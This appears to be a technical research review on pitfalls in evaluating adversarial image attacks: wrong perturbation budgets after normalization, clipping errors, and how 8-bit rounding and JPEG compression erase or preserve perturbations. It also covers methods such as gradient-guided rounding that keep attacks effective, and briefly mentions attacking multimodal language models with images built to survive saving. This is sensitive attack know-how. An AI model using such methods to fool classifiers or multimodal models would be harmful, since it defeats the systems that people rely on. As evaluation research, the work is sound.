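A script in the forum thread *PyTorch starters for NIPS 2017 Adversarial Attacks and Defense* may make this error. It normalizes images in the data loader and lists FGSM budgets from 0 to 0.3. If the attack adds those budgets to the normalized values, the largest one allows a change of about 18 pixel levels in the red channel, instead of the 77 it would allow on a 0-to-1 pixel scale.

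A smaller budget should lower the transfer rate. *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2021) compared seven attacks, all with a limit of 16 levels, on four surrogates and nine victims. Attacks that made larger changes on average generally transferred better. When Chen and colleagues modified the attacks to increase the average change, while stopping at the same loss on the surrogate, transfer improved in every case. When they fixed the root-mean-square change at 15 levels, nearly all the attacks transferred about equally well. If one attack works on 0-to-1 values and another on normalized values, a fourfold difference in budget could therefore make one look like the better method.

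Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, requires images with values between 0 and 1, and its default perturbation budgets, such as 8/255, are on that scale. According to its installation guide, users should put normalization in a layer of the model. The attack then perturbs and clips pixel values on the 0-to-1 scale, while the network still receives normalized ones.

### Wrong budgets and clipping in a published experiment

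Lindqvist (2021), in *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples*, made adversarial images directly on the preprocessed values of three Keras models. InceptionV3 uses values from −1 to 1, so one level on the 0 to 255 scale equals 1/127.5. Lindqvist first ran PGD on InceptionV3 with a budget of 8, the usual number for the 0 to 255 scale. This allowed a change of 1,020 levels, four times the full range. The resulting images were noise, and all of them fooled both VGG19 and ResNet50. With the budget corrected to 8/127.5, the transfer rates were 19% to VGG19 and 14% to ResNet50.

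Even those lower rates may consist largely of ordinary mistakes. Lindqvist counted images that InceptionV3 classified correctly when clean, but did not exclude those that VGG19 or ResNet50 already misclassified. Carlini-Wagner images whose largest pixel change averaged only 2 or 3 levels had almost the same rates, 17% and 12%.

Clipping caused a second problem. Attacks usually clip pixel values to between 0 and 1 to keep the image valid. Clipping Caffe-style values to this range puts every pixel within one level of the channel mean, which leaves a blank picture. Lindqvist observed this with an L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, another attack library. On ResNet50, an average of 149,604 of the 150,528 values in each image became exactly zero. The attack had transfer rates of 97 to 100% across the three surrogates, mostly because no classifier can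 recognize a blank picture.

The same kind of clipping may have distorted the PGD results. On ResNet50 and VGG19, Lindqvist found that positive pixel values fell by the perturbation budget and negative values rose by it, and used this pattern to build a detector. A gradient attack should move pixels of either sign in both directions. The pattern would occur if the code first clips each value to between 0 and 1 and then limits the change to the budget. With a budget of 8, a value of 100 would fall to 1, a change of −99, which the code would then reduce to −8 whichever way the gradient points.

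Clipping would also explain why FGSM's largest change was 151.061 even with a budget of 160, because 151.061 is the distance from the brightest Caffe-style blue value to zero. Lindqvist attributes the limit to preprocessing. If clipping was the cause, the PGD images were mainly lower-contrast photographs, and their transfer rates are weak evidence about adversarial transfer. InceptionV3's dark pixels follow the same pattern at the corrected budget, so the 19% and 14% are also doubtful. The 100% rate is still a clear example of a budget error, because the attack had replaced the photographs with noise.

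### Checking clean accuracy

The evaluator can find mistakes in the victim's preprocessing by running clean photographs through the code that will test the adversarial images, then comparing the accuracy with the published figure for the same weights. PyTorch lists 76.13% for its older ResNet-50 weights, 80.86% for the newer ones and 77.29% for Inception-v3. Keras lists 74.9% for its ResNet50 and 77.9% for its InceptionV3. The surrogate needs the same check because wrong preprocessing would give the attacker misleading gradients.

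The published accuracy figures are for the full ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 photographs. On a random sample of 1,000, an accuracy of 76% has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, so the full set is better for detecting small faults. If the evaluator keeps only photographs that the victim classifies correctly, accuracy should be close to 100%. A shortfall can also come from resizing or cropping, so it doesn't prove that normalization is at fault.

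Running the attack with a budget of zero extends the check to the attack code. In a forum thread entitled *AttributeError*, a user did this with a five-category classifier, which got 596 of 3,564 images right (16.7%), compared with the 88% reported in training. With a budget of zero, the perturbation could not have caused the drop. A zero-budget test can still miss bad clipping if the code limits the perturbation after clipping, because that last step restores the original image.

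Clean accuracy cannot reveal a wrong budget either, since clean photographs contain no perturbation. To check the budget, the evaluator can convert each adversarial image back to the 0–255 scale and subtract the original. An FGSM attack of 8 levels should change most values by 8. A change of about 1.8 suggests that the code applied 8/255 after ImageNet normalization, and a change of 4 suggests that it applied 8/255 on the −1 to 1 scale. The evaluator can also check the direction of the changes. Lindqvist's PGD images from ResNet50 had an average largest change of exactly 8 levels, so they would pass a test of size but fail a test of whether some dark pixels became darker.

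## Rounding adversarial images to 8-bit pixel values

Saving an adversarial image as an 8-bit file moves each fractional pixel value to a neighbouring whole level, by at most half a level if the software rounds to the nearest one. This change is negligible next to a perturbation budget of 16 levels. But some attacks change most pixels by only a fraction of a level, and rounding can then remove nearly the whole perturbation.

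### How rounding changes the size of a perturbation

Bonnet and colleagues start from a simple observation. If the original photograph came from an 8-bit file, its pixel values are already whole numbers, so rounding the adversarial image has the same effect as rounding the perturbation alone. With x for the original, u for the perturbation and R for rounding,

$$R(x+u) = x + R(u).$$

Let ρ be the L2 norm of u, measured in levels, and let n be the number of pixel values, so that ρ²/n is the mean squared change per value. Suppose first that the changes are much larger than one level. Their fractional parts are then effectively random, and each rounding error q is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1/2 and 1/2. Such an error averages zero and has a mean square of

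$$\int_{-1/2}^{1/2} q^2\,dq = \frac{1}{12}.$$

Since the error does not depend on the change itself, the two mean squares add up. The expected squared norm after rounding is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert R(u)\rVert^2 = \rho^2 + \frac{n}{12}.$$

Rounding makes a large perturbation very slightly larger. If the root-mean-square perturbation is 8 levels, rounding raises the mean square from 64 to about 64.08.

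The formula is inaccurate for small perturbations, because the rounding error then depends on the change. A change of 0.2 levels always rounds to zero, so its error is always −0.2. To cover this case, Bonnet and colleagues treat u as a vector of fixed length and random direction, and calculate how often a single entry exceeds half a level, one and a half levels, and so on. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, rounding shrinks the perturbation on average when ρ²/n is below about 0.08, or an RMS change of about 0.28 levels.

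With this many pixel values, the entries of such a vector closely follow a normal distribution, which gives the following figures.

| RMS change before rounding, in levels | Share of values that return to the original | RMS change after rounding, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | more than 99.99% | less than 0.001 |
| 0.23 | 97% | 0.17 |
| 0.28 | 93% | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 0.57 |
| 1 | 38% | 1.04 |
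| 8 | 5% | 8.01 |

At 0.28 levels, rounding changes the perturbation but hardly changes its norm. It returns 93% of the values to their originals and leaves the other 7% one full level away or, very rarely, more.

FGSM, a one-step sign attack, changes every value by the same amount, so all the changes round in the same way and the random model does not fit. With a budget of 0.4 levels, the whole perturbation vanishes, and with a budget of 0.6 levels, every change grows to a full level. Bonnet and colleagues found that, after rounding, FGSM had no effect on a ResNet-18 with budgets below half a level. Above half a level, it produced the same images as a budget of one level, and nearly all of those fooled the network.

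### Why smallest-change attacks fail and budget-filling attacks survive

Rony and colleagues reported a mean Carlini-Wagner norm of 0.47 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is an RMS change of 0.23 8-bit levels. If the perturbation were random, rounding would return 97% of the pixel values to the original. Real perturbations concentrate on some parts of the image, so a larger share of the changes may survive rounding, but usually not enough to keep the attack working.

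In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) tested adversarial images from 20 attack tools before and after converting them to whole pixel values. On 100 ImageNet photographs, Carlini-Wagner's success rate against Inception-v3 fell from 100% to 10%. The success rate of DeepFool, which also looks for a small change, fell from 100% to 23% on a ResNet-34. I-FGSM and MI-FGSM stayed at 100% on Inception-v3. In all these tests, the attacked model also supplied the gradients, so the figures describe losses on a surrogate rather than in transfer.

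Rounding can also undo attacks that make large changes to an image. Bonnet and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial images to make it more robust. Fooling this network took much larger perturbations, and in four examples the RMS change after rounding was between 7 and 12 levels. Rounding could not have erased perturbations of that size, yet three of the four images no longer fooled the network when saved as PNG files. The attack, an L2 version of PGD, had searched for the smallest perturbation that would succeed, so it probably left the images just across the boundary between two classes, where rounding errors of less than half a level were enough to push them back.

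A budget-filling attack has both size and margin. The weighted sum from Goodfellow and colleagues gives a rough idea of the difference. An attack that moves all 150,528 values of a 224-pixel image by about 8 levels, each in the direction of its weight, changes the sum by about 1.2 million times the average weight m. Rounding errors have random signs and mostly cancel. If all the weights have magnitude m, the typical combined effect of the errors is

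$$m\sqrt{n/12} = m\sqrt{150{,}528/12} = 112\,m,$$

or about one ten-thousandth of the attack's effect. A real network is not a single weighted sum, but the same cancellation helps to explain why I-FGSM and MI-FGSM lost nothing.

A default setting can remove this advantage. Foolbox, a library of attacks, follows its versions of I-FGSM and MI-FGSM with a binary search between the clean and adversarial images for the point where the classifier's prediction changes. The search turns attacks that use the whole budget into attacks that make the smallest change they can. When Bu and colleagues left it on, rounding destroyed 90% of the successes of both attacks. An evaluator who reads only the attack's name and budget would not know about the search.

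### A worked example with whole and fractional steps

If an attack on an 8-bit photograph has a budget of 16 levels and changes a pixel value of 100 in steps of one level, the value is always a whole number, so rounding does not change it.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses ten steps of 1.6 levels, so the final change in a pixel value depends on how many steps go up. For example, six up and four down leave a rise of 3.2 levels. If the gradient is never exactly zero and the value never reaches 0 or 255, the change must be 0, 3.2, 6.4, 9.6, 12.8 or 16 levels in either direction. Clipping to the budget never shortens a step, because ten steps in the same direction add up to exactly the 16-level budget.

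The table shows what happens to these changes when the software rounds, and when it truncates, which means that it drops the fraction.

| Size of the computed change | Size after rounding | Rise after truncation | Fall after truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 6.4 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 9.6 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 12.8 | 13 | 12 | 13 |
| 16 | 16 | 16 or 15 | 16 or 17 |

Rounding never reverses a change and shifts values by at most 0.4 levels, except near black or white. There, clipping at 0 or 255 can interrupt the steps and leave values on other fractions, which rounding shifts by at most half a level.

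Rounding can push the change over the budget if the evaluator resized the photograph in floating-point arithmetic before the attack and kept the fractions. If a resized pixel has the value 100.6, a rise of 16 levels takes it to 116.6, which rounds to 117 when the image is saved. The change from the resized original is then 16.4 levels, which exceeds the 16-level budget. Rounding the resized photograph before attacking it avoids the problem.

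Fractional originals also allow very small perturbations to survive rounding on average. In an 8-bit original, rounding always removes a rise of 0.1 levels. In a resized one, the same rise can take a value from 100.45 to 100.55, so the adversarial image stores 101 where the clean image stores 100. If the fractions are evenly spread, this happens to one value in ten, and the average difference between the saved images is still 0.1 levels. However, rounding adds random errors with an RMS size of about 0.29 levels, and a Carlini-Wagner image may still fail because its margin is too small to withstand them.

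### Truncation and its side effects

Truncation often happens by accident. Attack code usually works on a scale from 0 to 1, so the programmer multiplies the result by 255 and converts it to uint8, the data type for whole numbers from 0 to 255. That conversion drops the fraction. *Walking on the Edge* describes truncation as the usual way to convert finished adversarial images to whole pixel values.

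Even an attack with whole-level steps can lose a level this way. Most multiples of 1/255 have no exact floating-point representation, so a value that should be 16 may come out as 15.9999, which truncates to 15 but rounds to 16. In the example above, a pixel that should rise from 100 to 116 may reach only 115, and one that should fall to 84 may end at 83, a change of 17 levels under a budget of 16.

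Truncation also makes fractional values half a level darker on average, because its error falls between −1 and 0 instead of between −1/2 and 1/2. Its mean squared error is 1/3, four times that of rounding. A uniform darkening of this size should matter little to a classifier, but truncation has a stronger effect on small perturbations.

*DMS (2024)*, named after its method "Do More Steps", reports the percentage of Carlini-Wagner images that, after rounding, still fooled the ImageNet model used to compute them.

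| Attacked model | Rounded | Truncated | Fractions always rounded up | Direction chosen by the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 24.6 | 82.0 | 81.4 | 96.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 27.2 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 96.5 |
| VGG-16 | 33.7 | 75.3 | 74.1 | 92.7 |

Truncation preserves three times as many attacks as rounding on Inception-v3 despite introducing larger errors, possibly because it enlarges many of the attack's changes. If an attack raises a pixel value from 100 to 100.2, both methods return it to 100. If the attack lowers the value to 99.8, rounding returns it to 100 but truncation makes it 99. When nearly every value has changed a little, truncation therefore erases about half of the changes and enlarges the rest to a full level in the direction the attack chose. This raises a perturbation's RMS change from 0.23 levels to about 0.7. Always rounding up enlarges the rises in the same way,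 which would explain its almost identical results.

The truncated images therefore probably succeed because they contain a perturbation about three times as large. The 82% success rate is a poor measure of how well the original Carlini-Wagner perturbation survives saving. To measure that, an evaluator should round the values and clip them to between 0 and 255 before converting them to uint8. Comparing the reloaded file with the original will show whether the largest change still fits the budget.

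### Using the gradient to decide which way to round

In the gradient-guided rounding method of Bonnet and colleagues, each perturbation entry u moves either down to the whole number below it, ⌊u⌋, or up to the one above it, ⌈u⌉. The method weighs two costs, the squared size of the final change and the effect on the classifier. It measures the second with a loss, the probability of the true class minus the probability of a rival class, which is negative when the attack succeeds. If g is the gradient of this loss for a given pixel value, and q is the shift caused by rounding, the method picks the option that minimizes

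$$(u+q)^2 + \lambda g q.$$

The multiplier λ, a number of zero or more, sets how much the classifier's response counts. Comparing the two options gives a simple rule, which is to round up if

$$1 - 2\lceil u\rceil \ge \lambda g$$

and down otherwise.

A rise of 0.3 levels can be rounded to 0 or 1, and the rule picks 1 only if λg is −1 or lower, meaning that raising the pixel reduces the loss enough to justify the extra distortion. For a rise of 6.4 levels, λg must be −13 or lower to round up, because going from 6 to 7 adds 13 to the squared size. Every fractional change moves towards zero when λ = 0, and only the sign of the gradient matters when λ is very large. A binary search finds the smallest λ that leaves the image adversarial, which took at most 18 extra passes through the network on ImageNet photographs.

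Bonnet and colleagues tested the gradient rule on FGSM, I-FGSM, the L2 version of PGD and Carlini-Wagner, using the smallest perturbation that each attack could find. On a ResNet-18, ordinary rounding made all four attacks largely ineffective, and the gradient rule restored most of their success. At an RMS change of 0.4 levels, FGSM's success rate was ten points higher with the rule than without any rounding. This may be because the rule uses a second gradient, while FGSM normally uses only one. The rule usually increases distortion. In four example images for an ordinary ResNet-50, PGD perturbations measured 0.23 to 0.33 levels after ordinary rounding and no longer worked. With the gradient rule, they measured 0.32 to 0.51 levels and remained adversarial.

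The first stage of the method in *DMS*, called DMS-AI, computes the gradient of the classification loss at the finished adversarial image, then rounds fractional values up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. This stage has no term for distortion. If the rounded image still fails, a second stage estimates which pixels contribute most to the output and changes a selected share of them by one level. On Inception-v3, the Carlini-Wagner attack's success rate was 24.6% with ordinary rounding, 96.3% after the first stage and 97.6% after the second.

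### Rounding during the attack

Another solution is to round the image at every iteration, as Rony and colleagues did in DDN, so that later steps can compensate for the effects of rounding. The attack keeps the successful image with the smallest perturbation, and that image has already fooled the model with whole-number pixel values.

*Walking on the Edge* compares rounding only at the end with rounding at every iteration. It uses its own attack, boundary projection, which first crosses the boundary between two classes and then moves along it to find a smaller change. With 100 iterations, both versions fooled Inception-v3 every time. Rounding only at the end gave a mean L2 norm of 1.43 on the 0-to-1 scale, while rounding at every iteration gave 0.32. Adjusting the length of each step to allow for rounding reduced the norm to 0.28.

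Rounding can cancel a short step. If I-FGSM moved each value by 0.4 levels and rounded after every iteration, the image would never change. *Walking on the Edge* estimates that rounding is likely to erase an update to a 299-pixel image if the update's norm is below 0.1, or about 0.05 levels per value.

The same benchmark measured how much worse five attacks on Inception-v3 perform when pixel values must be whole numbers. Each attack used 100 gradient calculations. The last two columns count only successes with a perturbation norm of at most 1, which is an RMS change of about half an 8-bit level.

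| Attack | Mean norm, fractional values | Mean norm, whole values | Success within norm 1, fractional | Success within norm 1, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 4.47 | 4.90 | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, L2 version | 1.11 | 1.85 | 61% | 0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.37 | 1.70 | 23% | 0% |
| DDN | 0.28 | 0.43 | 99% | 97% |
| Boundary projection | 0.16 | 0.28 | 100% | 100% |

DDN and boundary projection still find adversarial images when pixel values must be whole numbers, but they need larger changes. With a norm of 0.28, boundary projection can change only about 2% of the pixel values, each by one level. The evaluators rounded the PGD and Carlini-Wagner images after the attacks had run, and these attacks no longer succeeded within the limit.

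With no limit on the norm, Carlini-Wagner succeeds 100% of the time in this benchmark even after rounding, compared with 10% in the tests by Bu and colleagues. This is probably because 100 gradient calculations were too few for the attack to finish shrinking its perturbations. Their mean norm of 1.37 is an RMS change of about 0.67 levels, well above the range in which rounding erases most values. A longer run would produce smaller perturbations, which rounding would probably destroy more easily.

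Bonnet and colleagues later combined the two ideas by replacing ordinary rounding inside DDN with their gradient rule. This version needed smaller changes to the image than the original DDN, and it also outperformed an unrounded DDN attack with the gradient rule applied once at the end. To attack language models that accept images, *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs (2025)* instead adds random noise at each iteration, with the same standard deviation as the error from saving, so that the finished image can tolerate that error.

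### How much rounding changes a transfer rate

Nearly all of these experiments test adversarial images on the model used to generate them. In transfer attacks, however, a perturbation that only just fools the surrogate rarely fools another model even before rounding, so rounding such images can do little to reduce transfer success.

Barni, Kallas and colleagues (2018) provide one of the few direct tests in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics*. They attacked networks that detect whether a photograph has been resized or smoothed with a median filter. The surrogate and the victim had the same architecture but different training photographs. I-FGSM always fooled the surrogate, both with changes of about 2.55 levels and with changes of about 0.26 levels. The larger changes also fooled the victim in 69% of cases for resizing and 85% for filtering, but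 the smaller ones did so in only 5% and 4%.

When Barni and colleagues repeated the experiments with rounded images, transfer changed little, and attack success fell mainly on the surrogate. The perturbation sizes explain this well. Rounding erases a change of 0.26 levels, which reduces the attack's success to zero on the surrogate but lowers it by at most a few points on the victim. Rounding also turns a change of 2.55 levels into 3, which slightly strengthens the perturbation that did transfer.

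*DMS* tested twelve attacks on ImageNet classifiers, using four surrogates and eight victims for each. The table gives the average transfer rates, in percent, for three of the attacks with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. AdvGAN trains a separate network to generate the perturbations.

| Attack | Rounded | Truncated | Fractions always rounded up | Full DMS method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 17.4 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 18.2 |
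| MI-FGSM | 35.4 | 35.3 | 35.1 | 35.8 |
| AdvGAN | 42.6 | 42.6 | 42.6 | 45.3 |

Across twelve attacks and four surrogates, the average rates for rounding, truncating and always rounding up never differed by more than 0.8 points. The full DMS method raised transfer by about one point on average, and by up to 2.7 points for AdvGAN. The choice of conversion therefore affected transfer far less than it affected the success of Carlini-Wagner images on the attacked model, which changed by 57 points.

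These transfer tables have no row for unrounded images, so they cannot show how much saving the images as 8-bit values lowers the attack success rate. All three ordinary conversions could lower it by the same amount. The gain from the DMS method could be recovered success, but it could also come from the method's extra use of the surrogate's gradient, which would make the attack slightly stronger even if saving did not lower the success rate.

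The size of the budget is also uncertain. The parameter list in *DMS* gives a maximum perturbation of 0.3, without a unit, for I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and several other attacks, and 6 for Carlini-Wagner on ImageNet. On the 0-to-1 scale, 0.3 is 76.5 levels, which would be plainly visible. It cannot mean 0.3 levels, because rounding would then erase the perturbation, but 86% of the I-FGSM images generated on Inception-v3 still fooled it after rounding.

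Even that 86% is hard to reconcile with a budget of 76.5 levels, which should leave ample margin. The attack may have stopped as soon as it succeeded, a setting that *DMS* mentions for some of its other tests. The transfer rates look more like those of a 16-level attack. Until the budget is clear, the one-point difference is weak evidence about the effect of rounding at 8 or 16 levels, although the arithmetic also predicts a small effect.

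No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested the same adversarial images on separate victim models both as floating-point arrays and as PNG files. *Dithering Defense (2026)* comes closest, but its defence rounds each colour channel to three values instead of 256. With this defence, a classifier's accuracy was 85.9% on clean images, 77.7% under MI-FGSM and 65.7% under SIA, an attack designed for transfer. Both attacks still lowered accuracy when the allowed values were more than 100 levels apart, so rounding to the nearest of 256 levels is unlikely to stop an attack that uses its full perturbation budget.

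## Saving adversarial images as JPEG

Saving an adversarial image as a PNG rounds its pixel values to whole numbers but loses nothing else. A JPEG instead stores the approximate strength of each of 64 wave patterns in every small block of the image. Saving as JPEG can therefore remove most of a perturbation, even one that changes pixels by whole levels, which a PNG would preserve exactly.

### From pixels to rounded coefficients

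*JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* (Shin and Song, 2017) describes the steps of JPEG encoding. The encoder first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into a brightness value, Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, and two colour values, Cb and Cr, which measure how far blue and red differ from that brightness. Raising all three channels of a pixel by 8 levels raises Y by 8 and leaves Cb and Cr unchanged, while raising red and blue by 8 and lowering green by 8 lowers Y by only 1.4 but raises Cb by 5.3 and Cr by 6.7.

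The encoder then usually halves the width and height of the two colour layers, because people see fine detail less well in colour than in brightness. Shin and Song do this by averaging each two-by-two group of pixels. If the signs in the last example flip from one pixel to the next, the colour changes in each group average to zero and only the 1.4 levels of brightness remain, whatever the quality setting. *The Rate-Distortion-Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) distinguishes this format, known as 4:2:0, from 4:4:4, which keeps the colour layers at full size.

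Next the encoder subtracts 128 from each value, cuts each layer into blocks of 8 by 8, and applies a discrete cosine transform. This rewrites a block f as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from completely flat (u = v = 0) to nearly a checkerboard (u = v = 7). The strength, or coefficient, of each pattern is

$$F(u,v)=\tfrac14\,\alpha(u)\,\alpha(v)\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} f(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16},$$

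where α(0) is 1/√2 and α is 1 for every other frequency.

The main loss comes in the following step. The encoder divides each coefficient by a number from a table, Q(u,v), and rounds the result. The decoder multiplies it back, so the recovered coefficient is

$$\hat F(u,v) = Q(u,v)\cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{F(u,v)}{Q(u,v)}\right).$$

At quality 50, the steps for brightness run from 10 to 121 and are generally larger for finer patterns. The colour table is coarser, with a step of 99 for most patterns. For any other quality q, the encoder multiplies both tables by 50/q if q is below 50 and by 2 − q/50 otherwise, then adjusts the results to whole numbers. Shin and Song's appendix has two misprints. It gives α as 0 above the lowest frequency, where it should be 1, and it prints 10 instead of 101 near the bottom right of the brightness table.

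### One grey block

If every pixel in a block is mid-grey (128), all the block's coefficients are zero after JPEG subtracts 128, so any nonzero coefficient in the adversarial version comes from the perturbation.

A flat shift of 4 levels in all three channels produces only the lowest-frequency coefficient, which is ¼ × ½ × 64 × 4 = 32. The quantization step at quality 50 is 16. Since 32 is exactly two steps, the decoder recovers the full shift.

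A checkerboard of +4 and −4 has the same L∞ and L2 norms, but its largest coefficient is at the highest frequency, where the formula gives about 26.3. The quantization step there is 99, so the encoder rounds 26.3/99, or about 0.27, to zero. The checkerboard's smaller coefficients at other frequencies are all less than half their steps, so they also round to zero and the saved block is plain grey again.

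| Quality | Lowest-frequency step | Flat shift: coefficient 32 becomes | Highest-frequency step | Checkerboard: coefficient 26.3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 | 32 | 198 | 0 |
| 50 | 16 | 32 | 99 | 0 |
| 75 | 8 | 32 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 3 | 33 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 1 | 32 | 1 | 26 |

At quality 75 the coefficient is just over half a step, so it rounds up and nearly doubles. The decoded pattern changes pixels by up to 12 levels at the centre of the block and by about half a level at its corners. At quality 73 the same coefficient rounds to zero. Stronger compression can therefore enlarge a perturbation before erasing it, so the loss need not grow steadily as quality falls.

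A photograph's own coefficients also affect the rounding and can make a perturbation larger, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Feature Distillation*. Suppose that the highest-frequency coefficient of the clean block is 30 at quality 50. The clean block rounds to 0, but with the checkerboard added the coefficient is 56, which rounds to 99. If clean coefficients were spread evenly over all values, about 27% would cross a rounding threshold, and the average change would still be 26.3. But the high-frequency coefficients of most photographs cluster near zero, so JPEG usually erases a weak fine pattern. At low frequencies, the coefficients vary more and the rounding steps are smaller, so a perturbation tends to survive with some added noise.

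Liu and colleagues also show that no coefficient of a perturbation can exceed eight times the budget. A quantization step is certain to erase a coefficient only if the step is more than sixteen times the budget. For a budget of 8 levels, the step must be more than 128, which is larger than any entry in the quality-50 table.

### Losses on the attacked model

Most JPEG experiments test adversarial images on the same network whose gradients were used to create them. They therefore measure how much compression weakens the attack on that network, but not how much it lowers the transfer rate to other networks.

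In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) used FGSM to attack OverFeat, an early convolutional network, on the ImageNet validation set. They then saved the adversarial images as JPEGs at quality 75. Accuracy on the clean images was 58%. A perturbation budget of 1 reduced it to 23%, and JPEG compression raised it back to 48%. Compression helped less at larger budgets, raising accuracy from 11% to 26% at a budget of 5 and from 9% to 17% at a budget of 10. Their procedure normalizes the images before the attack, so these budgets may be smaller than the same number of pixel levels.

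Dziugaite and colleagues checked whether any noise of the same size would have helped. For each image with a budget of 1, they shuffled the positions of the pixel changes that JPEG had made and added the shuffled changes to the adversarial image. Accuracy fell to 7%, so the recovery depends on where JPEG changes the image as well as on how much. They suggested that the photographs in the training data were themselves JPEG files and that compression moves an adversarial image back towards that kind of image, but they left this open. Resizing and cropping the photographs before the attack would also have disturbed the original compression blocks.

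Kurakin and colleagues reported a destruction rate of up to 80 or 90% for iterative attacks, but this figure covers blur, noise and JPEG together, so it does not give the rate for a particular JPEG setting.

In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) used small convolutional networks on 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images and German traffic signs resized to 48 pixels. As JPEG quality fell, FGSM and DeepFool at first succeeded less often, then more often again. They attribute the reversal partly to the distortions that heavy compression adds, which cause misclassifications even without an attack.

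On CIFAR-10, saving DeepFool images as JPEG at quality 100, where every quantization step is 1, removed most of the attack's success. Das and colleagues suggest that DeepFool mainly perturbs colour, which subsampling damages even at that quality. Pixel rounding is another possible cause, since it alone undid most of DeepFool's successes in tests by Bu and colleagues. Saving the same images as PNG and as 4:4:4 JPEG, neither of which subsamples colour, would separate the two causes.

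Shin and Song's figures are more useful for comparing settings because they include clean images. They tested a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and reduced every input to 8 bits, even in the condition without JPEG. The table gives accuracy in percent, so lower means a more successful attack.

| Images | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70.7 | 66.3 | 64.7 | 60.2 |
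| I-FGSM, 1 level | 1.6 | 34.6 | 47.4 | 52.0 |
| I-FGSM, 3 levels | 0.2 | 9.5 | 30.4 | 44.2 |
| FGSM, 3 levels | 4.8 | 14.6 | 23.1 | 35.4 |
| FGSM, 9 levels | 5.9 | 8.8 | 11.3 | 16.9 |

The effect of JPEG depends heavily on the perturbation budget. At quality 75, JPEG undoes about half the damage from I-FGSM at 1 level, but little of the damage from FGSM at 9 levels. With a budget of 3 levels, one-step images also survive strong compression better than iterative ones, as Kurakin and colleagues found. They attribute this to the subtler patterns of iterative attacks, but the size of the perturbations may explain part of it. Shin and Song's 3-level perturbations had a mean L2 norm of 4.51 for FGSM and 2.24 for I-FGSM.

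Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018), in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, found another reversal, on Inception-v3. They compressed each image until it reached a chosen peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of distortion in decibels that falls as the error grows. For I-FGSM images with a budget of 15 levels, accuracy was 1.6% without compression and 3.1% at 31 decibels, a typical error of about 7 levels. It rose to 22.9% at 28 decibels and 45.2% at 25, then fell to 39.3% at 23. Fixing the distortion gave each image its own quality setting, and Aydemir and colleagues suspect that this sometimes preserved the adversarial noise along with the picture.

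### How much of the perturbation survives

Accuracy shows whether an attack still works, but not which parts of the perturbation remain. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (Fardin, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examines the coefficients directly. Its perturbations are meant to stop people from fine-tuning an image generator on someone's photographs, so it does not measure classifier transfer. It also covers only four face images.

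Fardin and colleagues report that at least about 95% of the lowest-frequency coefficient's magnitude survived at qualities 50, 75 and 90. For other coarse patterns, their text gives 80 to 90%, but a figure caption gives 95% or more. At quality 50, 56.5% survived across the high-frequency zone, but only 15 to 20% in its finest corner. Coarser patterns survived better than finer ones, as in the grey block, although four faces are too few to establish the exact percentages.

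They also score how well a whole perturbation survives:

$$\text{survival}=\sqrt{\cos(\delta_{\text{before}},\delta_{\text{after}})\times\min\!\left(1,\frac{\lVert\delta_{\text{after}}\rVert}{\lVert\delta_{\text{before}}\rVert}\right)}.$$

The cosine is 1 when compression preserves the perturbation's direction, and the second factor lowers the score when compression shrinks the perturbation. The score rose from about 35% to 91.3% after Fardin and colleagues optimized the perturbation for JPEG. The second factor is capped at 1, so the score does not measure growth. The checkerboard at quality 75 also scores about 91%, although JPEG increased its norm by more than half, so an evaluator should report the ratio of norms separately.

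Fardin and colleagues argue that attacks which ignore JPEG put most of their energy into the fine patterns that JPEG removes. But when Liu and colleagues measured FGSM perturbations, they found the changes spread almost randomly over all 64 frequencies. An evenly spread FGSM perturbation of 8 levels has a typical coefficient of 8. At quality 75, that is more than half a quantization step for 21 of the 64 brightness patterns, so a sizeable part of the perturbation should survive. This fits Shin and Song's results for FGSM better than the idea that perturbations are simply high-frequency noise.

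### Evidence on transfer

Das and colleagues retrained their network on JPEG images at nine qualities, from 100 down to 20, starting each version from the weights of the one before. Attacks on the original network also fooled the retrained versions, but less often as the compression used in training increased. This is a partial test of transfer because the retrained versions derive from the attacked network, so they are more closely related to it than the separately trained victim in a normal transfer experiment.

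*A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (2026) used separate surrogate models to attack segmentation and object detection systems. JPEG compression at quality 90 had only a limited effect on the attacks, as did reducing pixel values to 6 bits. At quality 90, no quantization step for brightness exceeds 24, so this result is weak evidence of how well the attacks would work at quality 50 or 75, where the steps are larger.

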